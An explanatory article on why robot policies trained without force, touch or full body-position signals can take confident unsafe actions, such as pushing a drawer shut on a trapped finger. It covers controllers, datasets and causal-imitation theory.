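# Missing force, touch and body-position signals in robot training data, and confident unsafe actions

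## How a learned robot policy senses, moves and makes contact

In robot learning, a robot's behaviour comes from recorded examples or from practice, without an engineer writing out each movement. The robot learns a policy, which is a function that maps its sensor inputs to its next movements. Learned policies can now fold shirts, fetch objects and, less reliably, push plugs into sockets. Most of them rely on cameras, as Zhang and Deng (2026) point out in *Neuro Inspired Robotics*, and receive no measurement of how hard the robot is pushing. When something blocks a drawer, a person feels the resistance and eases off, but a policy without a force signal may keep commanding the same movement and can injure someone whose finger is in the way.

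The problem is worst in contact-rich tasks. *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) defines these as tasks that need sustained, changing contact in which motion and force depend closely on each other. Examples include fitting a peg into a hole, pushing a box and massaging a person. Picking up a cup and putting it down doesn't qualify, because the contact stays fixed once the gripper has closed.

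### Learning by copying

The usual way to train a policy is behaviour cloning. A person steers the robot through a task, often by remote control, while a computer records the sensor readings and the person's commands many times a second. A neural network then learns to produce the commands from the sensor readings. *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware* (Zhao, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) describes this as supervised learning from observations to actions. Training a network to label photographs works the same way, with labels in place of commands.

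Lee, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *SPACE*, write the goal of training as

max_θ E[ log π_θ(a_t | o_t) ]

where o_t is the observation at time t, a_t is the demonstrator's action and θ stands for the network's adjustable parameters. Training changes θ until the policy π gives the demonstrated action as high a probability as possible, on average, given the observation. The formula has no term for force or damage, or even for whether the task succeeded. It is also conditional on o_t throughout. A fact that the sensors missed can affect the action only through whatever trace it left in the readings they did take.

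Small mistakes are a known weakness of the method because one slightly wrong movement puts the robot in a position the demonstrations don't cover, where its next movement is likely to be worse. Zhao and colleagues reduced the problem with action chunking, in which the policy predicts a short sequence of future actions from one observation and so makes fewer separate decisions per task. With about ten minutes of demonstrations per task, their low-cost arms slotted a battery and opened a condiment cup with 80–90% success.

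A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a large policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot actions. Engineers build one by adapting a vision-language model, which has already been trained on images and text. *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) describes the standard design, in which the policy also takes the robot's measurements of its own body and outputs a chunk of actions, a grid of numbers with one row per time step and one column per direction of movement. *How Should Vision-Language-Action Models Use Proprioceptive State?* (2026) represents the body measurements as a window of the last K readings. K can be 1, in which case the policy receives the current pose but no information about how the arm got there. *ScaleVLA* (2026) extends VLAs to 552 billion parameters without changing this interface, and the part of the network that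 generates actions still works from the pretrained model's features, the robot's state and the type of robot.

Many VLAs draw their chunk at random from a learned distribution. The reason is that people do the same task in different ways. If half the demonstrators went round a cup on the left and half on the right, a network that minimises squared error will output something like the average, straight into the cup. Flow matching, a common alternative, avoids this. In training, the computer takes a demonstrated chunk A and random noise ε of the same shape and blends them:

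A_τ = (1 − τ)ε + τA, with τ between 0 and 1

The network learns to predict A − ε, the direction that leads from the noise to the demonstration. When the robot runs, the network starts from fresh noise and follows its predicted direction until it has a usable chunk. *ScaleVLA* does this in four steps. Two runs from identical inputs can therefore give different chunks, and how much they differ depends on how much the demonstrators' actions varied for similar inputs.

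### Four sensory channels

A sensory channel is one kind of input signal. Four of them matter for contact.

Cameras show where things are and whether they have moved, but they show force only through its visible effects. A gripper pressing on a steel plate with 5 newtons looks much like one pressing with 50. The view is also often worst when contact begins. In *Demystifying When and Why VLAs Fail in Contact-Rich Tasks* (Parés-Morlans, Kuhn and colleagues, 2026), a robot arm had to insert a power plug, and the plug's body hid the socket holes from the wrist camera. The scene looked almost still during the last corrections, which were smaller than a millimetre.

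Proprioception is the robot's measurement of its own body, such as its joint angles, the gripper's position and how far the gripper is open. It gives indirect evidence of contact. An arm that has stopped short of its target has probably made contact with something, but a policy can detect this only if it also receives the target, the speed or some earlier positions.

A force/torque sensor usually sits at the wrist, and some arms also have torque sensors in their joints. Shan, Zhou and colleagues explain in *Learning Physical Interaction* that a load slightly bends an elastic structure inside the wrist sensor, strain gauges turn the bending into voltages, and a calibration turns the voltages into six numbers, three for push and pull and three for twist. After correction for the weight of the gripper and its load, the wrist reading is close to zero in free motion and jumps at contact. In the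 plug task, the force rose when the plug touched the socket, fell as the pins went in, and rose sharply when the plug was fully seated, so the signal marked stages that the wrist camera could not show. The six numbers lack detail because they combine every load on the gripper into one total.

Touch sensors measure contact at their own surface. A soft gel pad with a tiny camera behind it shows the shape of the contact and the onset of slip, resolving details of tens of micrometres at 30 to 60 frames a second. Piezoelectric film picks up vibrations at thousands of cycles a second but can't measure steady pressure. According to Zhang and Deng, no existing type matches human skin on resolution, speed and force together, and most robot hands carry touch sensors only at the fingertips. When the robot pushes with a tool or through a drawer front, the signal from the far side has to travel through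 that object to reach the fingertips.

Human evidence cited by Zhang and Deng suggests that good vision does not make up for the other channels. People with anaesthetised fingertips, their hands in plain view, still picked up some objects, but they used excessive, poorly scaled forces and dropped others. A policy that receives no force or touch signal is in a comparable position, and is usually called a force-blind policy below. The term describes the policy's inputs, not the hardware, since many arms have force sensors whose readings never reach the policy.

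### A slow policy above a fast controller

A policy that receives no force signals still exerts force through a second layer of software. Zhang and Deng write that in nearly all behaviour cloning and VLA work, the policy outputs a position and a separate controller calculates the motor effort needed to reach it. The controller runs much faster than the policy. Parés-Morlans and colleagues sent policy commands 15 times a second to a controller that updated the joint torques 1,000 times a second, or about 67 updates per command. In *SERL*, a software package for robots that learn by trial and error, Luo, Hu and colleagues (2024) sent 10 commands a second to a controller that also ran 1,000 times a second.

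Two-rate control is used because large networks are slow and stable contact needs fast correction. Zhang and Deng report that one pass through a VLA takes 50 to 300 milliseconds. Safety is another reason for the split. Zhang, Dai and colleagues note that a learned system keeps a better stability margin when it sends targets to a compliant controller than when it commands torques directly.

Chunking further lengthens the interval between observations. A chunk typically lasts between half a second and two seconds, and no new observation affects the part the robot is already executing. By comparison, a human hand tightens its grip about 74 milliseconds after an object starts to slip. If something goes wrong early in a chunk, only the fast controller responds, by holding to the commanded positions.

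How hard it holds depends on the type of controller. Shan and colleagues reviewed 53 learning methods that use force or touch and found that impedance control was the most common compliant scheme. Impedance control makes the arm behave as if a spring joined it to the commanded position:

F = k(x_commanded − x_actual)

F is the force in newtons, the term in brackets is the gap in metres between where the arm should be and where it is, and k is the stiffness in newtons per metre. A full controller adds a damping term that resists fast motion. In free space, the spring-like force pulls the arm toward its target and fades as the gap closes. If an obstacle blocks the arm, the gap remains and the arm keeps pushing. Stiff position control, the only interface many robots offer, works similarly but yields much less. Neither controller distinguishes a surface the robot is supposed to press from one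 it has hit by accident.

Demonstrators use this spring. In Zhao and colleagues' system, a person moves a small "leader" arm and a larger "follower" copies it. To press on something, the person pushes the leader past the point where the follower has stopped. Zhao and colleagues recorded the leader's joint positions as the actions because the difference between the two arms' positions implicitly sets the force. A policy trained on such data can reproduce a firm press without any force reading. *Beyond Implicit Force* (2026) removes this difference from the training data by using the positions that the follower actually reached.

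How well a copied press works depends on how closely the new situation matches the demonstration. With a stiffness of k = 1,000 N/m, a target 5 millimetres inside a surface gives 5 newtons. If the surface is a centimetre closer than it was in the demonstration, the same target gives 15 newtons. The result can also depend on the individual robot arm. Lee and colleagues took a policy trained on commands from one Franka arm and ran it on a second arm of the same model, and success at moving a box fell from 98% to 18%.

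### The drawer

The running example from here on is a robot arm pushing a drawer shut. In one case the drawer runs freely, and in the other a finger is trapped between the drawer and the cabinet, hidden by the drawer front, with the rest of the hand out of frame. The policy is force-blind and receives one current image from each camera, an instruction and the arm's present pose. When the drawer is a finger's width from closed, those inputs look the same in both cases. They still look the same after the finger has stopped the drawer, because a single still image and a single pose carry no information about speed.

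Suppose the policy gives the same command in both cases, one centimetre forward, 15 times a second. A drawer that moves then opens at a gentle 15 centimetres a second. Let k be 1,000 N/m, and ignore damping. The force on the finger depends on the point from which the software measures each centimetre, a detail unrelated to learning.

If each command starts from the arm's measured position, the target is always one centimetre ahead of the arm. The force is 1,000 × 0.01 = 10 newtons, about the weight of one kilogram, and further commands don't increase it. The controllers in Luo et al. and Parés-Morlans et al. both start from the current pose. If each command instead adds a centimetre to the previous target, the target keeps moving while the arm stands still, so the spring stretches further with each command.

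| Commands sent | Time | Force, counting from measured position | Force, counting from previous target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.07 s | 10 N | 10 N |
| 5 | 0.33 s | 10 N | 50 N |
| 10 | 0.67 s | 10 N | 100 N |
| 15 | 1.00 s | 10 N | 150 N |

Adding to the previous target is no oddity. *EigenDEXplore* (2026), on dexterous robot hands, calls it a common alternative to commanding absolute positions.

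Absolute positions fall in between. If the policy outputs the location of the closed drawer, the target stays fixed, and the gap between the arm and the target is the distance left to travel. The drawer would press on a trapped finger 1.5 centimetres thick with about 15 newtons, plus any extra push the demonstrators gave at the end of the stroke. A chunk whose targets are all measured from the arm's position at the start of the chunk behaves much the same, as long as the policy has learned that the movement ends where the drawer closes.

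Counting from the measured position limits how hard the arm can push, and an arm that can never push with more than 10 newtons will not close a sticky drawer that needs 12. Lee and colleagues found that sending a desired displacement straight to a real arm's controller gave a success rate of zero, because the arm moved less than commanded. They added a small program that keeps adjusting the commands to the motion it observes. In the trapped-finger example, their published update rule would treat the stalled drawer like any arm that moves too little and increase the commands. With their learning rate of 0.2 and an adapter that starts out neutral, each command would be 2 millimetres larger than the last, and the steady 10 newtons would become 38 by the fifteenth command. Luo and colleagues took the opposite precaution and had the fast controller clip the gap between the target and the measured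 position, which limits the spring's pull wherever the policy puts the target.

Developers mostly choose among these conventions based on task performance. *Demystifying Action Space Design for Robotic Manipulation Policies* (Feng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared them in more than 13,000 trials on real robots and found that relative commands consistently beat absolute ones. The study scored progress on tasks such as touching a cube and moving a cup, so a convention can score well even if it would make the robot more likely to injure someone's finger.

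The stiffness and step size in the drawer example are illustrative round numbers, not measurements. The actual force would also depend on how much flesh compresses and arms flex. On many robots, a torque limit or safety stop would end the push before it reached 150 newtons, but whether that is soon enough depends on the limits that safety standards set for contact with the body. In any of these versions, a wrist force sensor would distinguish a free drawer from a blocked one early, because a free drawer resists with only a few newtons of friction, while a blocked one pushes back with the full force of the spring.

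## What robot training data records and what it leaves out

Most recordings used to train robot policies contain no measurement of contact force. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation*, a survey by Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026), lists 44 datasets recorded on real robots. All 44 include proprioception, but only 16 include force, torque or touch. The share with one of these contact signals is rising, from none of the ten datasets from before 2023 to eight of the fourteen from 2026.

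The table shows some of the larger or better-known collections. A trajectory is one recorded attempt at a task. The figures come from Ye and colleagues, except those for the TacClaw-Infinity dataset, which come from *TacClaw-Infinity* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026).

| Dataset | Kind | Size | Body signals | Contact signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open X-Embodiment | pooled robot data | 2.4 million trajectories | robot state | force, probably in part |
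| DROID | robot | 76,000 trajectories, 350 hours | robot state | none |
| AgiBot World Beta | robot | 1 million trajectories, 2,976 hours | robot state | force |
| ABC-130K | robot | 131,000 trajectories, 3,591 hours | robot state | torque |
| RH20T | robot | 110,000 trajectories | robot state | force, touch |
| REASSEMBLE | robot | 4,600 trajectories, 13 hours | robot state | force, torque |
| FreeTacMan | finger-worn gripper | 10,000 trajectories | gripper pose and opening | touch |
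| TacClaw-Infinity | hand-held gripper | 1 million trajectories, over 10,000 hours | gripper pose and opening | touch |
| Egocentric-100K | human video | 100,405 hours | none | none |
| MolmoB0T | simulation | 1.7 million trajectories, 5,800 hours | robot state | whatever the developer saves from the simulator |

### Robots, hand-held grippers, video and simulation

Open X-Embodiment pools recordings from many laboratories and 22 types of robot. Ye and colleagues list force among its channels, but the laboratories had different hardware, so probably only some of the recordings include force. Developers of large policies have mostly not used force data anyway. *Towards Forceful Robotic Foundation Models* (Xie and Correll, 2025) found that they pretrained these policies on images, language and joint or gripper positions. For Gemini Robotics, Google's team spent 12 months recording 2,000 to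 5,000 episodes for each of six tasks, but did not record force.

Among the datasets that record force, RH20T covers 147 tasks and also records touch and sound. Hoi! is the closest to the drawer example. *Can Visual World Models See Force?* (Tristram, Killeen and Navab, 2026) describes its recordings, in which a person operates drawers, doors and cabinets with a gripper that measures the applied force, while cameras film from the person's viewpoint and from the gripper.

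Even these datasets contain few contacts that went wrong. *MAIA* (Qiao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) counts about 10,000 anomalous trajectories in RH20T and 516 in REASSEMBLE, and lists none for Hoi! or FreeTacMan. Ye and colleagues report that developers often discard failed attempts. Putting a force sensor on every robot would still leave the trapped finger out of the data, because people are unlikely to demonstrate it.

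Hand-held grippers let people collect data without a robot. A person does the task with a gripper fitted with a camera, while software tracks the gripper's position and opening. The best-known design is the Universal Manipulation Interface, or UMI. The recordings contain no joint angles or motor behaviour because there was no robot arm. Touch is more common in these datasets than in robot data, and 11 of the 21 hand-held gripper datasets in Ye and colleagues' list include touch or force. Zhu and colleagues sent 200 devices with fingertip touch sensors to more than 50 locations for TacClaw-Infinity.

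Video of people is available in far larger amounts, up to 967,000 hours in the HumanNet collection, but it usually shows contact only from the outside. A few research groups have added force sensors to the fingertips and palm. Ye and colleagues explain that the soft sensors in sensing gloves react to the bending of the hand as well as to contact, so they can miss light touches or register them late.

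The biggest company collections of 2025 and 2026 also come from people, and they show little sign of including touch data. Generalist AI's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* reports 270,000 hours of real-world manipulation. For its next model, GEN-1, Generalist AI again trained the base model on data from low-cost wearable devices and used no robot data at that stage. AI Directory puts the newer collection at more than half a million hours and describes the devices as wearable pincers that record video and the movements of fingers and hands. The description doesn't mention force or touch, though the devices may still measure them. If they don't, the largest collection, about 50 times the size of TacClaw-Infinity, has no force or touch data.

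Some companies have started to record touch. AgiBot's 2026 release includes touch data but has 20,700 trajectories, compared with a million in its earlier dataset. *RoboTacDex* (2026) also includes touch and has 6,000 trajectories from a humanoid robot, while *VTouch++* (Hua, Li and colleagues, 2026) records fingertip touch across more than 380 two-armed tasks.

The written instructions paired with the recordings also leave out force. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Tactile-Force Alignment in Vision-Language-Action Models for Force-aware Manipulation*, point out that annotators write "pick up the cup" rather than "make a gentle press". A policy trained on such instructions has no examples linking words like "gently" to a lighter push.

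### Four ways a channel goes missing

"The policy has no force data" can describe four situations, which differ in how good the demonstrated actions are and therefore in what would fix the problem.

Sometimes the demonstrator felt the force but no sensor recorded it. This happens with ordinary hand-held grippers, most video of humans, and robot arms guided by hand without logging force. The demonstrated actions are good because the person adjusted them by feel. For example, someone closing a sticky drawer slows down, pushes a little harder and eases off as the drawer starts to move. The recording includes these adjustments but not the forces the person was responding to.

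Data recorded with a hand-held gripper also leaves out part of the action. The recorded action is the path the gripper took, which is the same whether the person presses lightly or hard on a rigid table, because the gripper stops at the surface. An arm under impedance control that follows this path has almost no gap between its target and its position, so it barely presses. If the tracking software places the path slightly below the table's surface, the arm presses with a force that nobody demonstrated.

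In other recordings, the demonstrator felt no contact force. DROID's operators steered the arm with hand-held virtual-reality controllers, which in their plain form pass no contact force back to the hand, so the operators had to judge contact by eye. An operator closing the drawer would push until it visibly stopped, and might keep pushing briefly afterwards. The demonstrated actions themselves are therefore worse, and a force sensor on the robot would only record the operator's poor force control.

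One measurable effect of these missing signals is slowness. Xie and Correll report that for grinding with a mortar and pestle and for peeling a zucchini, teleoperated methods took about 4.5 times as long as a human expert, while policies trained with force control took 1.3 times as long. *Generalist introduces GEN-1 general-purpose model for physical AI* (Hernández Dalas, 2026) reports that the company blames missing force feedback, delay and poor visibility for slow, less fluid teleoperation data. Generalist has a commercial interest in this claim because it built its models on an alternative to teleoperation data.

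Demonstrators feel contact better through some hand-held devices than others. Zhu and colleagues blindfolded nine people and had them slowly close three devices on a force gauge, saying "stop" when they first felt contact. On average, people noticed contact at 0.11 newtons with TacClaw, whose jaws the fingers move directly, at 0.49 newtons with UMI's trigger mechanism, and at 2.0 newtons with a sliding finger-loop design. The test was small and Zhu and colleagues designed TacClaw, but all nine participants did best with it. Someone using the finger-loop device can't deliberately demonstrate a touch of half a newton, because they wouldn't know they had made contact.

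Force feedback can restore some of the operator's sense of contact in teleoperation. Qiao and colleagues recorded CRIA, a dataset of abnormal contacts, using a leader arm that passes the robot's contact forces back to the operator. Xie and Correll caution that operators of such systems feel a processed and often scaled-down signal, and that the equipment is complex and often specific to one task.

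A third possibility is that the dataset includes force but the developer doesn't give it to the policy. Tristram and colleagues examined 13 image, video and robot models, including the VLAs OpenVLA, π0 and GR00T N1.7, and found that none takes force as an input. Any of them could train on RH20T's images without receiving its force readings. The demonstrations may be excellent, and the remedy is comparatively easy because the developer can retrain on existing data.

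Zhu and colleagues tested this remedy by training two VLAs on TacClaw demonstrations, with and without the touch signal, and running them on three robots, with 50 trials per task. Adding touch raised π0.5's average success rate from 50% to 74%, and StarVLA's from 46% to 73%. The gain came almost entirely from the two tasks that depended on contact. In sorting bottles, where the policy had to judge a bottle's state by touch, success rose by more than 40 percentage points for both policies. In stacking cups, StarVLA did slightly worse with touch (77%) than without it (79%). Both conditions used the same demonstrators and movements, so the missing input accounts for the difference.

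When a person guides a robot arm by hand, a wrist sensor can record the person's push along with the object's resistance. Xie and Correll describe projects that put sensors in the fingertips for this reason. A policy trained on the raw wrist signal would learn partly from the demonstrator's push, which will be absent when the robot works alone.

Finally, a policy can learn from a complete set of channels and then lose one in use because a cable breaks, a gel pad wears out, or a technician fits a different sensor. The demonstrated actions are sound, but the policy has learned to depend on a signal that is now absent or false. In the drawer example, a failed wrist sensor that outputs zeros gives the same reading as free motion, so a policy that learned to stop when the force rises would keep pushing on the finger. If its developers allowed it to move faster because it had the sensor, it could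 be more dangerous than a policy that never had one.

Some developers deliberately leave out force, touch or body-position signals to save the cost of sensors on every robot. Shan and colleagues describe methods that train a network to predict the missing signal from the remaining ones. Whether this works depends on how well contact force can be estimated without a force sensor.

These situations can also occur together. DROID's operators didn't feel the contact force, and the dataset doesn't contain it. Adding force sensors to the same set-up would record the force, but the operators still wouldn't feel it.

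### Why the gap persists

Cost is the most obvious reason force and touch signals are missing from robot training data. Cameras are cheap and don't need to touch anything, while Huang and colleagues describe precise force/torque sensors as expensive, fragile, hard to deploy in large numbers and incompatible with much ordinary robot hardware. Hand-guiding a robot is one of the best ways to let a demonstrator feel the contact, but it is tiring, and Xie and Correll warn that careless handling can damage the sensors.

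Touch data is also hard to pool. Developers can combine images from different cameras fairly easily, but touch sensors differ in what they measure, in resolution and in calibration. The 25 projects that Xie and Correll reviewed used 14 different sensor products, and only seven of the projects reported how much force their tasks involved. Most of the 25 trained on fewer than 200 demonstrations. Ye and colleagues conclude that researchers can't yet merge touch datasets the way they merge images and actions.

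Two gel sensors may give different force readings even if both produce images. Huang and colleagues found that the force behind a touch image depends on how the gel was loaded beforehand, so a single frame isn't enough to determine it. They built a machine that presses a touch sensor and a force sensor in the same way at the same time, and collected more than 10 million matched frames from six touch sensors. The frames help translate touch images into force, but they come from pressing shaped blocks onto sensors and include no robot tasks.

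Converting robot data to a common format can discard recorded force readings. To train one policy on many robots, developers often convert every robot's state and actions to a shared template. Ye and colleagues describe a template with 80 numbers. Each of two arms gets 29 of them: seven for the joints, nine for the gripper's pose, one for its opening and twelve for the joints of a robot hand. The other 22 are reserved. None of the named slots is for force, so a wrist sensor's force readings are lost in conversion unless the developer assigns slots to them.

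Simulators already compute contact forces, so they can supply force data without extra hardware, but those forces can be unrealistic. Ye and colleagues explain that many developers simplify contact or use coarse time steps to reduce computation, and that friction, motor delay, slack in the gears and the bending of parts are hard to model. A simulation can therefore look right but have the wrong forces. In one project that Xie and Correll review, a policy learned from 50,000 simulated examples of tool use with simulated touch, plus 400 real demonstrations. It coped better with new objects, but the simulated hammering was not much like real hammering.

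Researchers have also been under little pressure to record the missing signals. Most datasets concentrate on short tasks with little contact, such as picking things up and putting them down, for which cameras are often enough. Xie and Correll argue that few learned policies yet perform well enough for force to matter much. But the usual measure, task success, can hide the problem. Ye and colleagues note that a robot can complete a task while letting the object slip or squeezing it too hard. SoftVTBench, a recent dataset for soft objects, includes physical measurements that let researchers detect both faults even when the task succeeds.

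## How an unrecorded signal produces a wrong action

A policy can copy its demonstrations perfectly and still push on the trapped finger. The demonstrator could feel the finger, but for the policy it is a hidden variable, meaning it affects the right action but is missing from the policy's inputs. More demonstrations of the same kind or a larger network won't help, because the policy that best fits the data is wrong.

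### Averaging over what the demonstrator felt

Suppose a dataset has 100 demonstrations of closing the drawer. In 99 of them the drawer ran freely and the demonstrator pushed. In the other, the demonstrator felt a blockage and stopped. At the moment of that decision the camera images and the arm's pose, written o below, were the same in all 100. Behaviour cloning makes the policy match how often each action followed o, so a perfect imitator learns

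P(push | o) = P(free | o) × P(push | o, free) + P(blocked | o) × P(push | o, blocked)

= 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.99

The policy pushes with probability 0.99 whether the drawer is free or a finger is in the way, because its inputs are the same in both cases. The demonstrator's probability of pushing when a finger was in the way was zero.

Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, prove the general version and call it policy averaging. If S is the full situation and f(S) is the part of it that the learner observes, imitation gives

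π(o) = E[ π_teacher(S) | f(S) = o ]

The learner ends up with the teacher's action probabilities averaged over all the situations that look alike to it, weighted by how often each occurs in the training data. If the robot moved to a nursery where one in five closings trapped a finger, it would still push 99 times in 100.

A network that minimises squared error averages the demonstrated movements. The mean of 99 one-centimetre pushes and one stop is 9.9 millimetres, so with the spring stiffness used earlier the finger gets 9.9 newtons instead of 10. The demonstrated actions also vary almost as little as if nobody had ever stopped. A policy that draws its actions at random will sometimes draw a stop, but with 15 independent draws a second, there is an 86% chance (0.99¹⁵) of drawing none in a given second. A stop lasts only a fifteenth of a second, and because the inputs haven't changed, the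 next draw still has a 99% chance of being a push.

The figure of 0.99 comes from counting one decision per demonstration, but training usually counts frames. At 15 frames a second, a demonstrator who stops for three seconds adds 45 still frames, while each free closing passes through the same position in about one frame. Stops would then make up 45 of 144 frames, and the probability of pushing would fall to 0.69. That policy would be a little safer, but it would also hesitate in front of free drawers.

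Developers often filter out these frames. *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (2025) reports that a VLA trained on recordings with idle steps often got stuck, and that discarding the smallest movements, about a third of all actions, largely fixed the problem. *SCAP* (2026) removes near-stationary steps anywhere in a recording, however short the pause, and gives each frame it keeps the next remaining position as its target. Neither project involved people's fingers, but if a demonstrator felt the finger, waited for the person to pull it out and then closed the drawer, a filter like *SCAP*'s would turn that recording into one uninterrupted push, and the probability of pushing would rise to 1.

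Averaging also leaves out the caution that a person without a sense of touch would use. Weihs and colleagues illustrate this with a game of poisoned doors, in which the player chooses among four doors. The first gives a reward of 1, but the player has to find its code by trial and error. Of the other three, one gives a reward of 2 and two give a penalty of 2, and their order changes every game. The teacher knows which door gives the reward of 2 and always opens it. A student who imitates the teacher without that knowledge learns to pick one of the three at random, for an average of (2 − 2 − 2)/3, or about −0.67. The student would do better to find the code, but the teacher never demonstrates this because the teacher doesn't need the code. Similarly, a demonstrator who can feel resistance can close a drawer briskly. Someone with numb hands would go slowly or look behind the drawer front first,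 but the dataset has no examples of that.

### When a missing signal does no harm

A missing signal matters less if other signals carry the same information. Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim (2022), in *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, give the example of a self-driving car that learns from a human driver but has no microphone. Three variables, F, B and S, describe the traffic in front, behind and to the side. Each is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The horn H that the driver hears is

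H = F ⊕ B ⊕ S

where ⊕ is "exclusive or", so H is 1 when an odd number of the three are 1. The driver copies the horn, X = H, and scores 1 when the action X equals F ⊕ B ⊕ S and 0 otherwise. The driver therefore always scores 1.

With cameras on every side, the learner receives F, B and S. It can work out the driver's action without hearing anything, and it also scores 1. In the next case, there are no side cameras, F = 1 and B = 0.

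| Side traffic S (hidden) | Horn H (hidden) | Driver's action | Learner's inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | F = 1, B = 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | F = 1, B = 0 |

The two rows are equally likely and the learner can't distinguish them, so any action it takes is right half the time. The same is true for the other values of F and B, so every policy scores 0.5, however much data it learns from.

The recordings lack sound in both versions of the example. Imitation works in the first version because the cameras capture the information the driver got from the horn. A camera inside the cabinet could likewise capture the missing information about the drawer. The example is deliberately extreme because F and B together give no clue about the right action, while most real scenes give some.

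Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, had already worked out when imitation is possible for a single decision. They draw a causal diagram, with an arrow from each variable to the variables it influences. Let X be the action, Y the outcome and Z a set of variables that the policy receives. A learner can be sure of matching the demonstrator's outcomes if and only if some Z satisfies

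Y ⊥ X | Z, in the diagram without the arrows that leave X

The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of" and the bar means "given". Deleting the arrows that leave X removes the action's own effects, so any remaining link between action and outcome comes from a shared cause. The condition requires that, given Z, the demonstrator's choice provides no further information about the outcome. If it holds, copying P(x | z) is enough.

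The drawer example fails this test. The finger influences both the demonstrator's choice, by feel, and whether anyone gets hurt. The image and the pose don't break that link. Adding a force reading to Z would break it, provided the felt force was the demonstrator's only evidence of the finger.

Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim give the example of highway recordings from a drone, which miss the tail light of the car in front. The human driver scores 1 and the clone 0.5. Imitation would be possible if the tail light affected the outcome only through the driver's actions. So some signals can safely go unrecorded. For example, if demonstrators pause out of habit when they feel the drawer's rail click, leaving the click out of the data does not make the policy worse.

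Kumor and colleagues extend the condition to a series of actions X₁, …, Xₙ, where Zᵢ holds variables available before action Xᵢ. They check each action in a diagram where the imitator already makes all the later decisions. Each action has to satisfy one of two requirements:

1. Xᵢ ⊥ Y | Zᵢ, without the arrows that leave Xᵢ.
2. Xᵢ no longer has any influence on Y.

They prove that this condition, the sequential π-backdoor, is necessary and sufficient. The second requirement allows a later action to make up for an earlier mistake. If the arm pushes the finger lightly and the policy then backs off because of something it observes, the first push may not matter. If the first push breaks the finger, it affects the outcome no matter what the policy does next.

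The condition is necessary only in the sense that, when it fails, no imitator can match the demonstrator in at least one environment that fits the diagram. Imitation may still work well in others. Kumor and colleagues generated 10,000 random environments for a diagram that fails the condition, and the average gap between demonstrator and clone was only 0.19%. The drop from 1 to 0.5 comes from examples built to be as bad as possible. But a small average gap is weak evidence of safety, since a drawer policy that pushes 99 times in 100 would also score well on average.

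The guarantee is also relative to the demonstrator. A remote operator who couldn't feel the drawer would have pushed on the finger too. A policy could satisfy the condition by matching that operator exactly and be just as dangerous.

Adding sensors doesn't always help either. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (Tagor, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) simulates a four-legged robot whose compass reading shifts with a hidden wind. In the demonstrations, the compass reading correlates with the expert's turns, so an ordinary imitator learns to turn by the compass and walks into walls when the wind changes. Similarly, a policy might learn to stop at red drawers if the few blocked drawers in its dataset all happened to be red. In the simulations, ordinary methods almost never succeeded, while the new methods, which ignore the compass and also practise in the simulator, averaged about 90% of the expert's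 success rate. The researchers knew the causal diagram because they had designed the environments, but a robot developer has to guess it.

### A policy's own action as false evidence

A policy that also received the last few frames could tell that the drawer has stopped. But this memory can introduce a different error, which Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues call self-delusion in *Shaking the foundations* (2021).

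Their example has two boxes, one with a prize and the other with a frog, and the prize is equally likely to be in either. An expert who knows where the prize is opens the right box every time. A model learns from recordings that show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew. The model works perfectly as a predictor of the expert. Before the expert acts, the model gives each box a probability of ½. If the expert opens box 1, the model predicts a prize with probability 1, which is correct because the expert's choice reveals where the prize is.

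When the model chooses, it gives each box a probability of ½, picks box 1 at random and adds that choice to its record of events. In all its training data, whenever box 1 was opened, the prize was in it. The model therefore predicts a prize with probability 1, as it would have for box 2, although the true chance is still ½.

Ortega and colleagues correct this by treating the model's own action as an intervention, written do(a), which means that something outside the recorded process set the action. The expert's choice depended on where the prize was, but the model's choice didn't, so it gives no information about the prize. If θ is the hidden fact, a the action and o what the model observes afterwards, the two calculations are

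P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a)

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". The only difference is the factor P(a | θ), the probability that the expert would have taken this action if θ were true. Without that factor, the model gives the prize the correct probability of ½.

The same formulas apply to a drawer policy with memory. Suppose one drawer in 100 is blocked. If demonstrators never push a blocked drawer, P(push | blocked) is zero. After its own first push, the policy assigns zero probability to a blockage, and no later observation can raise it. In a milder, more realistic case, demonstrators push a blocked drawer in 10% of frames, before they notice the blockage, and always push a free one. A blocked drawer never moves, and a free but sticky one fails to move in 5% of frames, independently in each frame.

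| Frames in which the policy pushed and nothing moved | Probability of a blockage, own pushes as evidence | Probability of a blockage, own pushes as interventions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 2% | 17% |
| 2 | 4% | 80% |
| 3 | 7% | 99% |

The images show the stall equally well in both columns. In the middle column, each push counts as a sign that a competent demonstrator found the drawer free, which cancels most of the evidence from the stall.

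Ortega and colleagues ran a similar comparison on a game with five slot machines, in which an imperfect expert mostly played the best one. The paper shows three runs of 20 rounds for each method. Models that treated their own choices as evidence tended to repeat them, and in two of the three runs they settled on a wrong machine. Models that treated their choices as interventions tried several machines in all three runs and ended up playing mostly the best one.

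They also point out that rich observations limit the problem. If the images show where the prize is, the policy's own action adds no false information. This is probably one reason camera-based policies do well at many tasks. Images help least at contact, where *ContactBench 1.0* (2026) reports that vision alone can leave important states ambiguous.

*Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction* (2025) notes that image-based robot policies often get worse when given past frames, so many projects leave history out. According to *BPP* (2026), most high-performing robot policies use only the current observation. The paper also describes a well-known failure with longer histories, in which the policy copies its past actions and stops responding to the current state. Developers therefore have a good reason to choose memoryless policies, even though these can't detect that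 a drawer has stalled.

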